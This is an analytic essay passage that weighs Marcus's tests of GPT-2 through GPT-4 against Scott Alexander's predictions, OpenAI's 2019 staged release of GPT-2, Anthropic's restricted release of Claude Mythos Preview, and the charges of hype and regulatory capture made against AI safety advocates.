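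The essay's author also objected to the tests on GPT-2. A language model learns to continue web text, not to tell the truth or help someone. People write "black sheep" more often than they mention that a sheep is white, so a model that predicts text well may still be wrong about the color of most sheep. Strange advice about a bear might therefore show only that strange stories about bears are common online. This objection is fair, but it also makes claims about the models' abilities harder to refute, because a defender can blame any bad answer on the prompt.

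Bender and Koller faced a similar problem with a possible counterexample they raised themselves. Some researchers had trained translation programs on separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if such programs ever matched ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggested it could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Given that alternative, it's hard to think of a score that would force them to give up their thesis.

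### The same prompts on later models

Marcus and Davis asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3 but never got it, so they tested it through someone else's account and published the results in *GPT-3, Bloviator* in August 2020. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the text with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw.

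Across 157 runs of about 80 examples, they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They had written the examples to be difficult and dropped some that a game powered by GPT-3 handled well, so the 45% success rate is weak evidence of performance on ordinary questions.

Scott Alexander returned to the subject in June 2022 with *My Bet* (2022). He took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and gave them to the newest version of GPT-3:

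| Prompt | GPT-2 | GPT-3 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| two trophies on a table, then another | five | three |
| one cookie on each of four plates | 24 | 4 |
| where keys left in a pub are now | with a genie in a tower | in my purse |
| what is left when a water bottle breaks | drops of beer | a third of a litre of water |
| drinking bottles of hydrochloric acid | you get sick of it | you will probably die |
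| dropping an anvil on your foot | it cramps | it bleeds |
| language of someone from Mykonos | Creole | Greek |
| language of someone from Trenton | Spanish | Spanish |
| language of someone from Hamburg | English | German |

Alexander counted between five and seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they were graded. When he rephrased the prompt about the keys as a plain question, GPT-3 answered that the keys were on the table in the bar. He also reran six prompts from the 2020 article and scored GPT-3's answers at 4.5 out of 6.

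Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, answered by rerunning their whole set of examples. GPT-3 succeeded on 40 of 80 (50%), compared with 45% two years earlier. Its answers were less bizarre and varied less, but some had got worse. For example, it correctly answered in 2020 that six frogs on a log become seven if two leave and three join, but in 2022 it said five. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had tested only prompts the old version got wrong, so he could find improvements but not declines.

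As a rough calculation, suppose a model gets each prompt right 45% of the time, at random, and never improves. If someone reruns six prompts it got wrong, it will get four or more right about one time in four. Alexander's six prompts are therefore weak evidence of progress, but the nine older ones are better evidence. If GPT-2 had about a 20.6% chance of getting each of those right, which was its score on Marcus's benchmark, it would get five or more right on a second try only about 2% of the time.

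A different worry was that OpenAI had corrected the famous failures by hand. A March 2022 blog post, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?*, describes a question about Donald Trump's tweets that had once drawn wild answers, including one about the prices of corn and krill, but now drew the same sensible answer from GPT-3 every time. Alexander had checked for this by trying a similar example alongside each of Marcus's prompts, and found no sign of cheating.

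A LessWrong user reported in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) that GPT-4 had answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post correctly. Commenters suspected that the prompts were in its training text by then, but the user had reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another commenter noted that the web pages containing the prompts mostly paired them with GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying should have reproduced the mistakes.

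Critics soon found other failures. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, analysed the model's answers to 21 new reasoning problems. He called its improvement over the previous model impressive but remained highly sceptical that it could reason.

### What Alexander and Marcus bet on

The bet in the title of Alexander's post was with a reader called Vitor, not Marcus. Vitor had argued that image generators confused the parts of a request because they had no internal model of the world, and that truly fixing this would take something close to full human-level AI. Alexander expected larger models to fix it and agreed to a three-year bet. Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus* index lists his later post, "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months". Alexander's own announcement that he won doesn't settle the bet, which was also about image generators rather than language models.

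In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus offered Alexander a different bet. If GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data, and OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to it, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find these failures. He disagreed with Marcus about what the failures meant.

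In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander wrote that he didn't see how the failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3 could show that the method would never work. GPT-3 reasoned better than GPT-2, and both were far smaller than the human brain, which has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters by an estimate he called irresponsible. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got only 73% right to GPT-3's 63%, though nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks an essential part of the brain. Alexander concluded that a model of the world might develop gradually out of simpler pattern-matching.

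One child is a very small sample, and a similar score doesn't show a similar process. But Marcus's examples were compatible with gradual progress, which was all Alexander needed to show. He was close to 50% confident that this picture was right.

He then made five predictions with probabilities. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, agreed with the first, found the second and third too vague, and accepted the last two as bets:

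| Alexander's prediction | His probability | Marcus's response |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | agreed |
| by 2030, a model with few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | too vague about what counts as a model |
| the first general AI will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "descendant" is too loose |
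| it will also need no deliberately added symbolic system | 66% | accepted, with an 80% chance that it will need symbols |
| it will also need no further major change of method | 40% | accepted, with a 90% chance that it will |

The men named no stakes and set no deadline for their two bets. The bets can be settled only once most people agree that general AI exists, so neither man has won yet. Even then, they might disagree about who won. Marcus said he would count it as a change of method if language models became one component of a larger system with a memory for explicit facts. If a system learned to use such a memory through ordinary training, both men could claim to have won.

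The psychologist Steven Pinker agreed with Marcus in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more…*. He doubted but didn't rule out that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. Even if it did, he wrote, that wouldn't show that GPTs were approaching general intelligence. He also remarked that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, which soon became outdated.

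### Do fixed examples mean a reliable model?

Marcus accepted that a newer model was more likely to get any given example right. He complained that the models remained unreliable, and that anyone who kept trying could still make them fail. He and Davis had heard that GPT-3 did better on some benchmarks if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Davis tried it with a question about when a dead cow would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months, because the cow had to be buried and a new one born.

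This is a better argument than any list of failures because it predicts that new failures will turn up after developers fix the old ones. That prediction held up to GPT-4. But people can find errors in human experts' work too, so the claim is informative only if it says how often models fail. One commenter on the GPT-4 results made the same point, arguing that if some class of problems really stays hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that they keep failing.

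GPT-2's reasoning was so erratic that it couldn't finish "A is bigger than B, B is bigger than C". Mathematics could plausibly have stayed hard for systems built on language models, but GPT-6 Astra now solves nearly every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4. Anyone who concluded from Marcus's tests that such systems would stay as erratic as GPT-2 at every kind of reasoning was wrong.

Astra's result of 2 out of 68 on open problems supports Marcus less than it seems to, because failing to prove something that no mathematician has proved shows a limit on ability rather than unreliability. Marcus uses "unreliability" to mean getting an easy question right one day and wrong the next, or right in one wording and wrong in another. Neither mathematics benchmark measures this for everyday questions about keys or frogs.

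A system with a high score can also be unreliable on long jobs. If it gets each step right 97.6% of the time and never catches its own mistakes, it will complete a 30-step job without error only 48% of the time (0.976³⁰ ≈ 0.48). The 97.6% figure is borrowed from FrontierMath only as an illustration, and a system that checks its work would do better. Still, Marcus could be right that a model isn't trustworthy enough for long, unsupervised work, even though Alexander is right that it has stopped making nearly all the mistakes on Marcus's list.

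Marcus wrote in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* that GPT-4 made him more convinced that such models were an "off-ramp" from the road to general AI. He also complained that nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's size, design or training data. The year before, he had promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could answer subtle questions about whole novels and films.

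Astra can't meet that condition however well it performs, because OpenAI also trained it with reinforcement learning. It also isn't a clean test of Bender and Koller's thesis, which applied only to systems trained solely on form. They allowed that language models might become important components of a system that does understand. A reward for correct answers arguably gives a model information that plain text doesn't. Both positions could therefore still be true of pure text prediction, but they were a poor guide to what companies could build on top of it.

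## OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2

Text can do harm even if the program that wrote it doesn't understand it. Spam can be profitable even if very few readers fall for it, and a fake product review only has to look like the real ones. So even if the critics were right about everything GPT-2 lacked, OpenAI could still have had good reason to worry about how people would use it. Many researchers thought the worry was unfounded, and some saw the warning as advertising.

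### The announcement of 14 February 2019

OpenAI named four malicious uses for models like GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. It added that there might be others it couldn't foresee. Because of these concerns, it withheld the full model, the training text and the training code. It released only a much smaller model and the code to generate text with it.

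OpenAI called its decision to hold the model back, and its public discussion of that decision, "an experiment", and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model themselves. It hoped the decision would limit how many organisations did so at first, and give the field time to discuss how to publish risky work, as people in biotechnology and computer security already did. It promised to return to the subject in six months.

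OpenAI did not write in the post that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release". The closest it came was its reason for withholding the model, which was concern about "large language models being used to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". That concern was about a class of models, most of which did not exist yet.

### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they published nothing before an agreed time, so a wave of stories appeared on the same day. According to The Next Web, a technology news site that found the alarm ridiculous, much of the confusion arose because half the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they hadn't known this model to be dangerous but couldn't rule it out.

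A day after the announcement, Cockburn (2019) wrote in The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* that the software was "too dangerous to make public, its creators say". The article's direct quotations from OpenAI are all milder. When OpenAI released the full model in November, The Verge's headline, reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*, also attributed the judgement to OpenAI. In April 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* put the phrase in quotation marks and said OpenAI had "declared" it.

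The paraphrase has some basis, since a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse evidently thinks releasing it would be somewhat dangerous. But it made OpenAI's tentative judgement sound firm, and turned a worry about where language models were heading into a claim about one program. GPT-2 did little harm, as far as anyone could tell, which is strong evidence against the headline but much weaker evidence against what OpenAI wrote.

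But OpenAI's email can't explain all of the alarm. The Next Web itself later ran a piece by a writer who had tried an updated release of GPT-2 and was "legitimately terrified for the future of humanity" if nobody found a way to detect machine-written text.

### What researchers objected to

Many language researchers said GPT-2 was nothing special, according to Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). It was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months before. Howard, who co-founded the AI group fast.ai and had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, agreed that the algorithm was not a big advance. But he thought the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that something can be done at all. He also said that every layperson he had talked to about GPT-2 was amazed.

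Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered the same complaint with benchmark results in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply a passage's last word, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 99 to 8.6, while people score 1 or 2. The gain was small on a collection of Wikipedia articles, where GPT-2 scored 17.5 and the older system 18.3, but the older system had trained on that collection and GPT-2 hadn't. Zelikman also noted that the results did not seem to be levelling off, and he expected further gains.

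He was right about that. The critics' standard looks poor in hindsight, because dismissing a model as only a bigger version of the last one would also mean dismissing GPT-3.

Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model's results early while no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, jokingly asked whether people should stop making babies, since every new human could spread fake news. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told critics that part of the idea was to have this conversation.

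The early briefing is good evidence that OpenAI wanted attention, but weak evidence that its concern was insincere, because anyone who wants a public debate about a risk also needs attention. LeCun's joke leaves out the words "at scale". OpenAI was worried about software that could write thousands of fake articles, whereas a new human writes them one at a time.

In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) objects that OpenAI presented GPT-2 as research but withheld the parameters and training text that other researchers needed to verify the published results. She called one of the "too dangerous" headlines "overwrought". But after she prompted a half-size version with the false statement that vaccines cause autism, she began to see why OpenAI had hesitated. The model continued with a fluent, confident passage and links to two real scientific papers,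 neither about vaccines or autism. She had to run it several times to get text that good, and even then the text contradicted itself.

### What withholding the model could achieve

The most practical objection was that others could easily build their own GPT-2. Howard estimated the cost from the first GPT, which had taken a month to train on 8 graphics processors, the chips that do the arithmetic in training. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. A server with 8 processors rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost around $50,000. He doubled this to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy the hardware for about $20,000.

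Howard guessed that, at those prices, withholding the model would gain at least a couple of months before another organisation caught up, and he thought this time was valuable. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details. An attack that comes without such warning is called a zero-day, and Howard didn't want the AI field to treat zero-days as normal.

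But the same prices would keep out small organisations without stopping the users he feared most. He thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government, which could easily spend $100,000 on swinging an election, while the people trying to identify and counter its propaganda might not have the tool. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

Zelikman was more confident that OpenAI was right. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking popular support. Someone had already sent the US Federal Communications Commission fake comments in favour of ending net neutrality, but they were exposed because they all had nearly the same format. Writing varied comments by hand is slow and expensive. GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied, plausible ones, and its trouble staying coherent in longer pieces didn't matter for this purpose.

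He conceded that the companies and governments with the most to gain could build their own model, and he expected a copy to be online within a few months anyway. His case therefore depended largely on precedent. He wanted researchers to practise on an example with limited consequences before a more dangerous one arrived, and he hoped lawmakers would use the time. This argument is better than the one about astroturfing, because a few months' delay would have done little to protect anyone from a permanent problem.

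### Nine months of releases

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It would publish successively larger versions of GPT-2, watch how people used them, and meanwhile share the biggest ones with selected partners.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
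| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later revised these figures. The news site Synced (2019) reported the last release the same day.

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. Increasing the model from 355 to 774 million parameters raised its score by 0.65 points, but roughly doubling the size again raised it by only 0.19. OpenAI treated this small final gain as a reason to release the full model. But the scores don't measure how cheaply a propagandist could produce text in bulk, which was OpenAI's original worry.

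In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. OpenAI noted that a person had generated the samples and chosen which ones to show, to imitate a real disinformation operation. The 72% figure therefore applies to articles that a person had selected, and unselected GPT-2 articles would have seemed less credible.

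A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. The experiment showed that this misuse was possible, but not that anyone was doing it.

OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, and judged this too low for a detector working alone. In August it had said a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments on a website are machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would catch 95 of the machine-written comments but also flag 495 written by people, so about five in six of the comments it flags would be false positives. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch practically all 100 and wrongly flag about 10.

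Its best-known finding was that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI hadn't found a case of either. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't know about every threat, and its trouble detecting generated text further weakens the finding, because people don't report fakes they haven't noticed. Even so, heavy misuse would probably have left some trace, since GPT-2 needed several tries to write a decent paragraph.

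By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. In August, as Mitchell recounts, two graduate students at Brown University published a full-size copy they had trained on Google's computers with student research credits. They argued that releasing it was the best protection, since such models can help detect machine-written text. By withholding the model, OpenAI had kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for about six months, somewhat longer than Howard's minimum.

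### Effects on how developers publish

OpenAI also meant the warning to change habits in the field, and for a while it did. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided against releasing the large version of a conversational system based on GPT-2. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of Grover, their fake news generator, while they studied how to detect its output. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

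Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but he dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports this case and says that many machine-learning researchers criticised OpenAI, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop publication norms, even if this model was not especially risky.

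*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access to a model, because testers may fear losing access for publishing unflattering results if the developer decides. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described staged release as contested but still recommended by some. As an example of its failure, the paper cited Stability AI, which had offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the model itself. Somebody leaked the model after 12 days.

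Most companies instead tested a model, added safeguards and then let the public use it, according to The Decoder. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an interface it controlled, so people could use the model without having a copy. In 2019 Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release of GPT-2 was not very useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

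The warning may also have backfired. In June 2024 Clark, by then a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suspected that OpenAI had provoked people into building and publishing models like GPT-2, and that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had just released the original. Leahy's first announcement and the Brown students' arguments fit this explanation, but they can't confirm it.

### Clark's verdict after five years

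Clark voiced his suspicion in a retrospective in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He recalled that he and his colleagues had seen in GPT-2 all the larger models that would follow. Outsiders saw "weird marketing for a trinket", a betrayal of openness, or young people making claims about a world they didn't understand.

He judged that every use they had listed, good and bad, had since happened, but mostly with much better systems and much later than they had expected. He also thought the effects had so far been less significant. People were using AI for the malicious purposes OpenAI had named, yet "the internet still has integrity". The most disruptive use, producing low-grade content to earn money online, was not on the list.

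Clark thought the timing was wrong because he and his colleagues had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, although few groups had OpenAI's skills and resources. Ordinary abusers needed something easy to use, and misuse grew once simple interfaces such as ChatGPT existed. He also regretted that OpenAI had no experiments to support most items on the list. It had compared synthetic news with real news, which gave people something to argue about, but it had offered nothing similar for impersonation.

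Meanwhile, the cost of copying GPT-2 had fallen sharply. Clark calculated that training it would cost about $250 in 2024, down from a public estimate of $50,000 in 2019. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of a GPT-2-class model at around $20. At either price, no release policy could have prevented people from obtaining such a model for long.

Clark concluded that people who foresee a risk "have a poor record" of judging its timing, scale and severity. He had become wary of licences for AI developers and of proposals to halt AI development worldwide, because governments rarely give back powers. But he stood by one request in the 2019 post, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

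Clark was judging his own work, and he gave no counts of fake articles or impersonations. Later evidence from the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman fits his account. In 2026 Kroah-Hartman said maintainers had been receiving "AI slop", machine-written reports of security flaws that were obviously wrong. These reports resemble the automated spam that OpenAI predicted, though he found them "kind of funny" and wasn't really worried. His example doesn't show how much machine-written propaganda or phishing there is, so the evidence that these misuses occur is much stronger than any estimate of their scale.

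OpenAI's announcement was partly a false alarm and partly an early warning about later models. Holding back GPT-2 only made sense if that model might do serious harm in 2019, and there is no good evidence that it did. The announcement's list of misuses was about language models in general, and by Clark's account all of them eventually happened.

Calling a failed warning "early" can be an excuse, since anyone can defend it by pointing to models that don't exist yet. OpenAI's list partly avoids this problem because it described recognisable acts, such as impersonating someone online, though it gave no dates or amounts. So OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse, but it expected them too early and probably overestimated their importance. Many of its critics were right that GPT-2 would do little harm, but "only a bigger version" was a bad reason to expect little from later versions.

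### Claude Mythos Preview

Three of the seven people who signed the 2019 announcement, Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic also withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It gave the model only to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, to find and fix security flaws in software. Anthropic planned to test safeguards on a less risky model before making models of this class widely available, and a release with safeguards followed in June.

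Marcus's charge was "scare, hype, release", and events did happen in that order with both GPT-2 and Mythos. But a developer that sincerely wants to give others time to prepare will also warn, attract attention and release later, so we can't judge a developer's sincerity from the order of events. It's more useful to ask whether the model could do what the company claimed, and whether outsiders could check.

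Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and wrote a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

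All these figures come from Anthropic, and most of the outside experts The Decoder quotes were describing a trend, not a test of this model. Kroah-Hartman, for example, said that "the world switched" about a month earlier, in contrast to the earlier slop, which hadn't worried him. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports of flaws. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution to be justified in this case.

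That support is indirect, but much better than anything OpenAI could offer in 2019. The people who maintain OpenBSD can check whether a reported flaw exists. They can't as easily confirm that the model found it without human help, or that the thousands of unpublished flaws are as serious as Anthropic says. Still, the claim comes with several named examples that outsiders can test, so "hype" describes it poorly.

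Anthropic's arrangement also partly addresses Howard's worry that withholding a model leaves defenders without it, because selected defenders got the model first. But it doesn't help the many organisations outside that group, and it's unclear how much time the arrangement gained, since Willison pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws.

The GPT-2 alarm failed, which is a reason to be somewhat sceptical of the judgement of the people who raised it and now run Anthropic. It has no bearing on whether the flaw in FreeBSD is real. Clark could defend the 2019 list by pointing to what later models did, but Anthropic can't defend its warning that way because it was about something a finished model could already do.

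## How AI safety advocates are seen, and how they answer

Outsiders cannot test the claim that AI may kill everyone within ten years the way they can test a reported software flaw, so people often judge it by who makes it. Philip Ball recounts in Prospect that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%. Critics dismiss people with such views as "doomers", and much of the criticism is about their motives.

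A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick may want to sell you a new one, but you can check by trying to pick it yourself. His motive matters only if you have to take his word.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that a company would warn you 90% of the time if it were. If warnings are good for business, the company might also warn you 80% of the time when there is no danger. Hearing the warning should then raise your estimate only to 11%. If the company would give a false warning just 20% of the time, your estimate should rise to 33%. So proof that a company profits from its warnings can bring your estimate back to about 10%, where you started, but not lower. Whether 10% was a sensible starting point depends on evidence about AI.

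### Warnings as advertising

Emily Bender, who co-wrote the octopus argument, said in a 2023 thread that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype", reasoning that software that could take over the world must be amazing. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes the thread and describes what the computer scientist Cal Newport calls "doom trolling", or scaring people about a model to convince investors that it is powerful. AI executives accuse each other of this too. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the restriction "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* points out that OpenAI restricted a security tool of its own soon afterwards.

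One way to test this charge about motive is to look at what the same people said before they had anything to sell. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, does this for Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The oldest document Alexander cites is a 62-page debate about strategy between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, dated 27 October 2013. According to Alexander, this is when Amodei began discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry.

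In a July 2017 podcast interview, Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said that he mainly worked on safety, on a team that so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to be first, and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

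These documents are strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell Anthropic's products. They don't rule out that he now finds those fears commercially useful, since a person can start to profit from a belief years after forming it. Hedley's story, if he remembers it correctly, also makes Amodei look better and OpenAI look worse.

Warnings from people who resign are harder to explain as advertising. The Nation remarks that nobody has clearly explained how an employee who attacks his company on the way out could be marketing it. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that most of the AI company employees who agreed to interviews published by Palisade Research had already left their jobs,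 because companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction. A company that wanted to spread the message would presumably encourage them to discuss it.

Alexander goes too far when he claims that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than anyone else. To show this, he would need to compare rates of concern inside and outside the companies, but he offers only a survey of mostly academic researchers and a list of examples. He counts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, among those with no ties to a major AI company, just after saying that Hinton quit Google to speak out. Alexander also mentions that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his business should discount LeCun's reassurances too.

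Another common reply is that the warnings make terrible advertising. Fast Company doubts that a brand gains much by telling customers how its product might ruin their lives, and The Nation notes that the public is becoming more hostile to AI. But in Newport's theory the advertising is aimed at investors, who have kept investing. The Nation expected Anthropic to sell shares in October at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and found it unclear whether the warnings had helped. Companies also sometimes choose bad marketing strategies, so a poor result is weak evidence of what they intended.

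### Rules that favour large companies

Alexander says the most popular conspiracy story about AI companies is about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In this story, the companies warn of disaster, governments respond with strict rules, and only the biggest companies can afford to follow them. As a hypothetical example, a $5 million annual safety audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million.

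*AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, describes two camps of doomers. One consists of ideologues from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has come to treat AI as a leading threat. The other is corporate and led by Anthropic. The article accuses both of wanting permanent gatekeepers who would shut out small companies and developers who publish their models freely. It accepts that most doomers sincerely believe in the emergency, but objects that they trust only people like themselves to handle it.

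That version of the charge doesn't depend on anyone lying, since an honest professor could propose a rule that happens to protect OpenAI from competition. Alexander's evidence that many worried people have no stake in the companies helps to show who wants rules, but not who would benefit from them. Finding that out would mean working out which companies each proposal covers, what it would cost them, and whether it exempts small ones.

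Companies' private lobbying would also be useful evidence. Belshaw's *AIs and alignment with human values* quotes an essay's claim that OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement. If this second-hand account is right, it fits better with the idea that OpenAI wanted to look responsible, or hoped to help write weak rules, than with the idea that it wanted strict rules to crush its rivals.

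Some people who worry about AI also take regulatory capture seriously. In the LessWrong discussion *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of regulation hadn't thought much about how capture could make the extinction risk worse. Another participant said their main argument was that regulation often misfires, but a world without it is even more doomed. Ngo disliked arguments of this form in general. The disagreement is about whether a bad rule is better than none, and questioning anyone's motives doesn't help resolve it.

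Money may soon make the motives harder to separate. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees who care about AI safety to become very rich when their companies go public, and to spend some of the money on politics. Only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to receive it. If those groups come to depend on fortunes made at AI companies, they will be hard to call independent, however sincere the donors are. Leicht also warns that money spent too narrowly and visibly raises suspicion.

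### Distraction from present harms

Ball lists harms that AI already causes, including the theft of creative work, the energy used by data centres and the loss of jobs. He thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from them. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes that if we regulate for "a future fantasy", "we lose sight of where the real power lies". Ball thinks the best reply to the warnings concerns "the framing", not the probabilities. Bender complains in the same article about who counts as an expert. She says journalists treat people from the industry with awe, whether they are hopeful or afraid, and put critics in the "sceptics box".

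This charge is mainly about the effects of the warnings. Ball even suggests that industry leaders have come to believe their own myths. But the charge also depends on whether the warnings are accurate. Calling them a "fantasy" assumes they aren't, yet an extinction risk of 10%, for example, would deserve a great deal of attention.

Ball doubts the risk, arguing that general machine intelligence is a badly defined idea and that very few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that AI is already conscious. He is probably right that the definition is arbitrary, but consciousness matters less than he implies. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is also sceptical of forecasts of doom, accepts that software can do terrible damage without being self-aware or even autonomous.

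In early 2025, Rethink Priorities asked about 2,800 American adults to rate statements about AI from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree) for its survey *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*. A statement about present problems, such as bias and loss of privacy, averaged 1.4, and one about severe danger averaged 1.2. People who agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other, which is evidence against the charge that worrying about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. The researchers contrasted the public with advocates for each cause, who have sometimes disparaged each other's work.

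In the focus groups reported in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the case for safety rules worked with both conservatives and liberals when it began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, and only then moved on to AI agents that escape control and to future catastrophes.

However, Stilgoe's worry is about governments, and lawmakers with limited time may deal with only one of the problems even if voters care about both. Counting the laws and enforcement cases that follow a wave of warnings would test his claim more directly than surveying voters.

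### Failed predictions

The writer Casey Mock says that doomers' predictions have been "nearly without exception, wrong". He mainly complains that they imagine politicians as reasonable players in a game. He argues that they spent years warning about AI that its makers couldn't control, without asking what the US government would do once it heard that this technology would decide the course of history. Marcus quotes this approvingly in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), but the passage doesn't list the predictions with their dates and outcomes, which we would need to judge their accuracy.

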